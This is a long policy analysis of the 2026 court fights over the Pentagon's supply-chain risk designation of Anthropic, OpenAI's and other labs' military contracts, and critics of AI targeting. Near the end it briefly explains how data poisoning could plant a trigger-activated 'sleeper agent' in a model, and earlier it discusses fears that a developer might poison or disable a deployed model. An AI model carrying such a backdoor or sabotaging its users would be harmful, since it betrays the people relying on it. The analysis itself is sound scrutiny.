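Nobody in the litigation disputed that the government may decline the terms, and Lin's rulings allow the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The Pentagon could have let the agreement lapse, bought from another lab, or specified a different model in the software it orders from contractors. Notice &amp; Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted after a hearing in May that the department had used a rarely invoked supply-chain law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

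The government told Lin that the ordinary channels would not have dealt adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is probably its best reason for using a special power, given how the military obtains Claude. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum justifying the decision did not give this reason, and that existing procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred.

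### Two supply-chain laws

On 27 February, Hegseth went far beyond changing vendors, saying that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence. Formal determinations dated 3 March designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

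Under this law the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from the systems used for intelligence, command and weapons, and from certain products that go into them. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which measures he considered. The law gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

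The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is broader in two ways that became important. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and its list of threats ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but it can act at once if it finds an urgent national security interest.

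A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit against an exclusion under the 2018 act, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic therefore brought two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit over the 2018 act and one in Lin's court in San Francisco over the older law, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and Trump's order to all federal agencies.

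### Sabotage under the 2010 law

Michael gave the government's reasons for the designation under section 3252 in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. He argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an operational veto and so met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. He also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

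In her ruling of 27 August, Lin rejected both arguments. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not at a company openly stating its conditions in a negotiation. Anthropic's evidence on the risk of interference was undisputed. A copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it.

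Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael had called Lin's preliminary injunction in March "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors". By August the government was contesting few of the facts. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern, and that Anthropic might instead "poison" a future version.

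Lin replied that many software vendors could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in that the department had stopped trusting it. She thought that if distrust were enough, the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult or arrogant, and the statute's conditions would mean nothing.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that might have tested its reasoning. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. In six identical letters, Hegseth told congressional committees that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he did not discuss any.

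Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. One piece of evidence was an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. It is hard to believe he would have written this to someone he suspected of planning sabotage. The email would make more sense if he thought the danger lay in the contract terms, because new terms would remove it. The 2010 law does not cover that kind of danger, but a majority of the D.C. Circuit panel decided that the 2018 law does.

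### "Manipulate" under the 2018 law

The panel showed early sympathy for the government, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

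Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to integrate Claude into its systems was a risk the statute covers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also noted a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way.

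None of this is sabotage, so the ruling seems to depend on a wide reading of "otherwise manipulate". On that reading, a developer manipulates how a system works by training a model to withhold something the user wants, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Anthropic has described the majority's rule in similar terms, complaining that it applies "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

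The wording of the 2018 act gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" instead of copying "adversary" from the older law, and "manipulate" implies hostility less clearly than "subvert" does. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts often read a general term in that position as covering only things similar to the items before it, and a published restriction on use has little in common with sabotage.

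The wide reading would also apply to labs other than Anthropic. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that alone can make a lab a supply-chain risk, the secretary could designate any of them, provided he also found that excluding the lab was necessary for national security.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented. According to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed with the majority about the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. They write that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition, but that was the majority's view, so they almost certainly left out a "not". If so, her reading would give the newer law limits much closer to those that Lin found in the older one.

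The California and Washington rulings can both be correct interpretations, because they concern different statutes. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly damage a system, while the Washington majority asked whether Claude's built-in limits might make a system fail. Anthropic can't reach a copy of Claude after delivery, which is a good answer to the first concern but not the second, because a model that nobody can alter can still refuse a task.

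### Contract dispute or punishment for speech

The two courts contradicted each other on the constitutional questions. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win by showing that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

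Lin held that Amodei's public arguments about AI in surveillance and weapons were protected, even though they concerned a contract under negotiation. She relied on officials' own writing to determine their motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the talks became public.

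The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without public comment. Lin did not accept this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern. That reason is not very strong, because the Pentagon had adopted a new policy in the meantime, and a buyer can come to reject an old term without wanting to silence anyone.

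The breadth of the government's orders is better evidence. A disagreement over weapons and surveillance does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why an Army supplier could not sell Anthropic something unrelated to defence.

Courts usually give the government more latitude to act on what its employees and contractors say than on what the general public says. Lin held that this latitude did not apply, because a ban on private business is an exercise of sovereign power that a customer could not impose. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that earlier case law had settled that question against the government.

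The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a condition the department considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. The panel had leaned this way in its April order, which described a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

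The courts may have considered different speech. Lin focused mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute, whereas the majority's finding, as Stanciuc reports it, is about the company's support for regulation. An official might not care about a company's views on regulation and still punish it for embarrassing him in the press.

They were also judging different decisions. The designation under the 2018 act concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors use for defence work, so it looks more like a purchasing decision than Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings does. The majority therefore had an easier case to defend than the one before Lin. But Hegseth made both decisions in the same few days, so the hostile language he and Michael used is still relevant to the designation.

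The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that, without real urgency, the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before applying such a damaging label. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written answer before such a listing. In September, the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion. Anthropic says it first saw the factual basis on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

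### What contractors and agencies may do now

The two rulings apply to different orders, so both can be in force at once. Lin's ruling sets aside the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It does not affect the designation under section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit left in force.

| Activity | After Lin's ruling of 27 August | After the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September |
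|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Permitted, by lawful means | Permitted |
| A contractor uses Claude on Pentagon work | The section 3252 ban is void | The section 4713 ban applies |
| A contractor uses Claude for other customers | Permitted; Hegseth's wider ban is unlawful | Outside the section 4713 ban |
| A civilian agency uses Claude | Permitted; the agency may also choose another supplier | Outside the section 4713 ban |
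| The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" from its suppliers | Unaffected | Unaffected |

A defence contractor can thus use Claude in a product for hospitals but not in software it supplies to the Army. Cases in between are harder, such as when engineers have used Claude to write part of a military product. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

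Hegseth's announcement created much more uncertainty than the law required. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised his ban on commercial dealings, but he had not withdrawn it by the time of Lin's ruling. In March, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the designation was limited in scope (Lyskawa, *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature*, 2026). Contractors who had read only Hegseth's announcement would have thought they had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

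More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's claims. She held that the company had not proved its argument that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its technology. She ruled against his order because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no chance to respond first, so a similar order issued for a better reason and through a fairer process might survive. She also dismissed one statutory claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions.

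Her ruling may not last either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit doesn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so the conflict over retaliation could continue for some time.

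### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority's reading of the 2018 act gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also said that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice by invoking urgency in one conclusory sentence, and that the majority had wrongly excused this as a harmless error. Anthropic said it had received less due process protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations do. To support its speech claim, it cited Hegseth's public attacks on its rhetoric and ideology, and Lin's finding of direct evidence that its speech had motivated the parallel designation.

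The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept if the majority's reading lets the secretary exclude a supplier for limiting what its product will do. Most companies that sell AI to the government limit their products in some way, and they would want to know whether they could be excluded for it.

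Two days later, the full court had still not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic won, contractors could use Claude on Pentagon work again, but only if the Pentagon accepted it. The Pentagon could still demand "any lawful use" from every lab and buy only from those that agreed.

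## The view that lawful use is acceptable with safeguards run by the developer

OpenAI was one of the labs that agreed. On 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, it signed an amended contract that put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks for "all lawful purposes". The next day it announced limits that sounded much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens.

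OpenAI reconciled the two by relying on its own safeguards more than on contractual bans. Its models would run only in the cloud, never on a drone or other device in the field. The company would operate the safety stack, made up of the refusals trained into a model, the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring around them. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

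This position avoids the complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto, because the law decides what the military may do. It is also meant to give the developer a way to check compliance, which Anthropic did not have. OpenAI said its arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, and that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

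If that description is accurate, OpenAI can run and update classifiers on the deployed system. That is more control than Anthropic had over Claude, and it would allow something close to the interference the Pentagon said it feared. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, but the contract may also restrict OpenAI's control in ways the company has not published.

The extracts on OpenAI's website cover permitted uses and contain no terms on the cloud, the safety stack or termination. Some of those terms may be in the amended contract described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contract has a clause on embedding OpenAI's engineers with the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations, and a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

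Outsiders can't tell what happens when a classifier blocks a task that the Pentagon's lawyers have approved. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who claims that the classifiers would not be allowed to stop anything the government had determined to be legal. If the source is right, the safeguards might catch misuse by individual users but could not enforce a limit that the Pentagon disputes.

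It is similarly unclear what the contract says about the model's own refusals. OpenAI says the phrase "minimal refusal rates" came from a Pentagon draft and that the department removed it after the company objected. Biddle reported that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document containing the phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. In the 27 February version, the government blacked out the text under the same heading.

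The right to terminate depends on the wording too. OpenAI said it could end the agreement if the Pentagon violated its terms, but that right would not cover a use the terms permit, even if most readers would think it crosses a red line.

### The general clauses

The first published clause lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with its operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". This permits intelligence analysis, planning and target recommendation. Only the protocols might forbid something the law allows, and OpenAI did not name any. The Pentagon has six tenets for responsible AI, but the congressional auditor quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says they come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

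Another clause forbids using the system to take over high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a human. The system may still advise on those decisions, and it may make any decision for which no rule requires human approval. The clause would prevent automated social-credit scoring only if a law or policy already required a person to approve the scores.

OpenAI's contract also requires any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. The requirement comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and the contract cites the version of 25 January 2023. This requirement would have little purpose if the rest of the contract excluded such uses.

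For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, an executive order, and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. This still allows constrained monitoring, and the same legal authorities determine how much constraint is enough. The military may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit it.

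### The March amendment on surveillance

These terms did not clearly cover Amodei's main example, the purchase of Americans' location and browsing records. Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts had raised this possible gap within days. On 2 March, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added two sentences to the agreement.

The first added clause says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". An analyst could no longer use OpenAI's models to build a dossier on a particular American from purchased phone records, even if buying the records was legal. This restriction goes beyond the February text and is close to what Anthropic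 had wanted. However, the added language begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that the ban goes no further than those laws.

Tech Policy Press asked how a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance would apply to incidental collection. Suppose an analyst searches a purchased dataset for a foreign agent's contacts and the model also summarises the movements of several thousand Americans. The analyst did not set out to monitor them, so the Pentagon could say the search complied. The ban would be stronger if it also limited which of these results the military could keep and how it could use them.

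OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two published sentences contains this promise. Other parts of the military also do intelligence work, and the February clause on intelligence activities would apply to them.

### What the weapons clause adds

The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that Altman had announced no change to the terms on lethal autonomous weapons. The February text bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" already "requires human control".

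If a statute requires human control, the clause adds no restriction, because the contract's general permission already excludes unlawful uses. If only Pentagon policy requires it, the clause makes a breach of that policy a breach of contract too, which might allow OpenAI to terminate. If no rule requires it, the clause does not prohibit using the model to direct the weapon.

No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren 2026). The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each engagement. The contract's clause refers to "human control", not "human judgment", so the Pentagon could argue that its policy rarely triggers the clause.

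In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) made the fullest objection, concluding that the clause adds no significant constraint to "all lawful purposes" and quoting several lawyers who agreed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the only real restriction beyond the law was the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, that the words after "all lawful use" were mostly "window dressing".

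That goes slightly too far, because the Pentagon's contractual duty to follow its own policy has some value to the other party. But it has much less value if the Pentagon can rewrite the policy during the contract.

### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

OpenAI responds that the Pentagon cannot escape the limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the contract was signed.

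Howard and Versweyveld replied that American courts would usually read such words as meaning the law at the time someone acts. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During a banking crisis, federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, but Congress later abolished that treatment. The contracts required the banks to comply with "all applicable statutes", and on Howard and Versweyveld's reading the Court took this to include later laws. Parties who want to preserve the old rules can write an explicit "freezing clause", but the published extracts do not contain one. Even with such a clause, the government could still change the law, though it might owe damages.

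Some of their other precedents fit less well. In one, a railway had given a couple free lifetime passes in 1871, and the Supreme Court held that it could no longer honour them after Congress banned free passes in 1906. That case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract. Critics of the Pentagon deal mostly worry that the government will instead relax its rules. The Pentagon could still lawfully follow the stricter version, so OpenAI could in principle have bound it to do so by contract.

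However, OpenAI does not seem to have written this into the weapons clause, which refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. Only the sentence on testing cites a dated document. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as merely describing current policy, but a court might read "must undergo" as an obligation and the date as fixing what it requires. If so, the Pentagon would have to keep testing autonomous systems to the 2023 standard, but it could still remove a requirement for human control. Mulligan's explanation is useful evidence of what OpenAI meant, but she was speaking for only one of the parties.

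### Weapons and the cloud

OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under this contract because such weapons would need edge deployment, which the contract does not cover. This argument is reasonable for drones and missiles that must work despite jamming, since a drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. It also does not depend on how anyone interprets the law.

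The argument is less convincing for weapons with a reliable connection. A fixed counter-drone battery could take instructions from a distant server, and so could software that assigns targets to many weapons from a command post. In either case, OpenAI would have to rely on its safety stack and staff to notice such use, and how well those work as enforcement is a separate question.

The cloud restriction also covers only this deployment. In the drone-swarm contest for which OpenAI's partners proposed an open-weight model, OpenAI's role was to turn voice commands into digital instructions. That role excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This commitment is narrower than the general red line and easier to check, because it names the functions the model may not perform.

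### From a red line to conditions

In July, OpenAI published five pages of principles for national security partnerships. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the principles apply to the company's existing Pentagon work and that the restrictions announced in February are "consistent" with them. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process and gave his independent judgment.

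OpenAI's red line in February was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." In the July principles, OpenAI instead rules out the use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and explains that this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about what type of target the system may engage, for how long, over what area, and under what constraints.

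A commander might authorise a battery to shoot down one class of drone within ten kilometres of a base for the next six hours. The software then finds, selects and attacks each drone without further human approval. This is an autonomous weapon system under the usual definition. Anyone reading the February red line would think that OpenAI had refused to let its models direct such a system, but under the July principles the company could support it after a review.

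The two statements are consistent if "autonomous" in February meant a weapon with no limits set by people, but OpenAI did not define the word that way. The July principles fit better with the contract clause, which also allows autonomy where the rules do not require human control. On the night of the deal, Altman first announced "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The July principles are closer to that wording too, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

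OpenAI and the press still repeat the short version of the red line, which leaves out the conditions. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects a ban on using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed the same words to the July principles, but they appear only in the accompanying post, which uses them to describe the contract. OpenAI could prevent this confusion by adding the conditions whenever it repeats the red line.

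The principles are stricter than the red line in other respects. They cover systems that only recommend targets. If software automates a substantial part of targeting, OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of its role, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. Human judgment must also be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". The company recognises that reviewers may defer to a model, lack time to assess its output, or be unable to intervene. A system in which an officer approves every target could therefore still fail OpenAI's test if the officer approves a hundred an hour.

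The surveillance principle is also broader than the March amendment, because it protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not only US persons and nationals. Another principle excludes uses that facilitate war crimes or other gross violations of humanitarian law. OpenAI would presumably have to judge such violations for itself, since a government rarely describes its operations that way.

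The principles do not categorically separate offensive from defensive operations, since the same capability can serve either. In 2024, OpenAI defended its partnership with Anduril partly by describing it as defence against drones. Now a defensive purpose would count in a project's favour but would not be enough on its own to justify it.

In February, OpenAI said it could verify compliance independently, but its July text refers to highly sensitive environments where its "visibility may appropriately be limited". Government officials with the right authority and access are supposed to oversee the system in these environments, with audit logs or classifiers as additional checks where the risk justifies them. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee them.

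### Past decisions as "case law"

Whoever applies words such as "appropriate" and "meaningful" must largely decide what they mean. OpenAI plans to do so through a set process in which each decision about a proposed use becomes a precedent for later ones. It compares this to common law, in which court decisions make general rules more precise, and says the principles will develop their own "case law".

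Suppose OpenAI approves the counter-drone battery above because its targets are unmanned, the area is small and an operator can stop it. A contractor then proposes the same software for a moving convoy, where civilians may be nearby. The reviewers would have to explain which facts justified the earlier approval and whether those facts still hold. This should make decisions more consistent and let the company learn from cases its drafters did not foresee.

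But a court hears from opposing parties, usually publishes its reasons, and can be overruled on appeal. OpenAI wrote the principles, will decide the cases, and earns money when it approves one. The document does not name the people who will decide, and it gives no one outside the company a right to object. OpenAI commits to sharing the precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but not with the public. A series of approvals, each slightly wider than the last, could change what the company permits while the published text stays the same.

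Secrecy will sometimes be unavoidable, since the facts of a military project may be classified. OpenAI could still publish anonymised summaries, or at least the number of proposals it has refused.

### Terms at Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. The agreements that followed seem to differ, although little of their wording is public. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

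Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI's February agreement set an "all lawful use" standard. The agreement's other terms do not appear to be public. Press accounts give more detail about Google's contract, and they mostly follow a report in The Information. These accounts include Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and an article by Tom's Hardware.

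| Company | Permitted use | Known limits | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | The clauses published in February and March | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | No domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but no right to veto lawful operations | Google must help adjust settings and filters when the government asks |
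| xAI | All lawful use | None public | Not public |
| Microsoft and Amazon Web Services | Lawful operational use | None public | Not public |

Google's language on weapons is in one way broader than OpenAI's. It does not depend on whether an existing rule requires human control, and it mentions target selection, as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported. But it apparently says the system "should not" be used in these ways, which is weaker than a prohibition. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google must also help change its filters on request, so it gave up the technical control that OpenAI bases its case on.

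A company that has no veto over a model it has already supplied can still decline to build new systems. In February, Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

The terms for Microsoft and Amazon matter because both host other developers' models. If an agency uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's classified cloud, Microsoft's contract may determine whether OpenAI's limits apply. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements, and asked whether they were identical and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. The Intercept found no section on oversight in the xAI and Google documents it had received, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may still contain one.

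Emil Michael told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the Pentagon had made sure it had several. This is sensible purchasing, but it limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Once the competing models all run on the same network, an officer may be able to give Grok a task that OpenAI's classifiers have blocked.

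## The view that developers should not supply models for targeting or weapons

Some critics want developers to refuse to supply models for targeting or weapons, even where a person makes the final decision to strike. They think no contract terms or safeguards would make such sales acceptable. Rights groups, some safety researchers and many of the labs' own employees hold versions of this view.

The fullest version of this view is the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, by the digital rights group Access Now and Amnesty International. They published it on 15 June 2026, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026). Its signatories include 137 organisations and 165 individuals, dozens of whom gave Google, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as their employer.

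The statement asks companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that commit "possible violations of international law", which could exclude almost any army at war. It also asks them not to sell decision-support systems for the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and to withhold such systems from other military decision-making, such as planning, until genuine accountability and human control are possible. A lab that followed all this could still help an army draft memos if the army had no record of possible violations.

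Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May about the human rights risks of military use. The exchange published in Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) includes only OpenAI's reply, because Anthropic had not answered by then. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the use of AI in conflict was "increasingly unavoidable", so the relevant question was how to limit the harm. It repeated its three red lines and said it would work with the Pentagon to "remediate" any breach it found. This does not really answer the signatories, because even if armies will inevitably use AI, it does not follow that any particular company must sell it to them.

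### Reliability and the hope of precision

Anthropic says frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The signatories quote this and apply the same concern to systems that only propose targets, because people who review proposals quickly may simply approve them.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, bases her objection on how engineers assess safety-critical systems. They make a narrow claim that a test could disprove, such as that software misses fewer than one military truck in a thousand in daylight footage, and then test the system against it. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) complained that discussions of military AI had neglected this method. A general-purpose model has no single task to make such a claim about, and good results on summarising reports are little evidence that it can recognise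 a missile launcher.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. It calls for foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs sell, to meet the same risk thresholds as other defence systems. A model could in principle meet those thresholds, so this is an argument against selling untested models, not all models.

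Errors can also accumulate. In 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, published the report *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told an interviewer that such a chain consists of several algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If three stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. Khlaaf also said that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation without checking the evidence.

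Most of the evidence of harm concerns systems that are not foundation models. Khlaaf and her co-authors' main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used for targeting in Gaza, and they acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. In the AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (2025), Khlaaf called new reporting the first confirmation that armed forces were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. The reporting established that the models were used, but not how often they were wrong.

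Supporters of military AI reply that human analysts make mistakes too, and that better software could spare civilians by detecting a family or a school that a tired analyst missed. If they are right, a developer's refusal would lead to more deaths. OpenAI told Amnesty that AI could help democracies "protect people", but gave no figures on casualties.

A fair test would compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI, but the US military may be unable to supply the data. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. Airwars reports that a spokesperson, when asked about al-Rawi, said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

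The missing data weakens the critics' claims as well. Vision of Humanity cites a count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the 2026 Iran war, in which US forces used AI to speed up their decisions. The count doesn't show how many of those people would have lived if US forces had not used AI. The joint statement concedes that much about AI's role in the strikes remains unclear.

Even if AI made each strike more precise, it could increase total civilian deaths by enabling more strikes. If it halved the civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The signatories cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 48 hours, so the increase in strikes could be large.

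### Security and the rival supplier

Even an accurate model might be unsafe for military use because of how developers make it. Labs train commercial models on vast amounts of web material, and Khlaaf and her co-authors warn that an adversary can plant malicious examples there, a technique called data poisoning. This could produce a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. If the trigger were an unusual phrase in an intercepted message, testers would miss the problem unless their tests included that phrase. The workers who score a model's answers during training could also corrupt it by giving bad scores on purpose.

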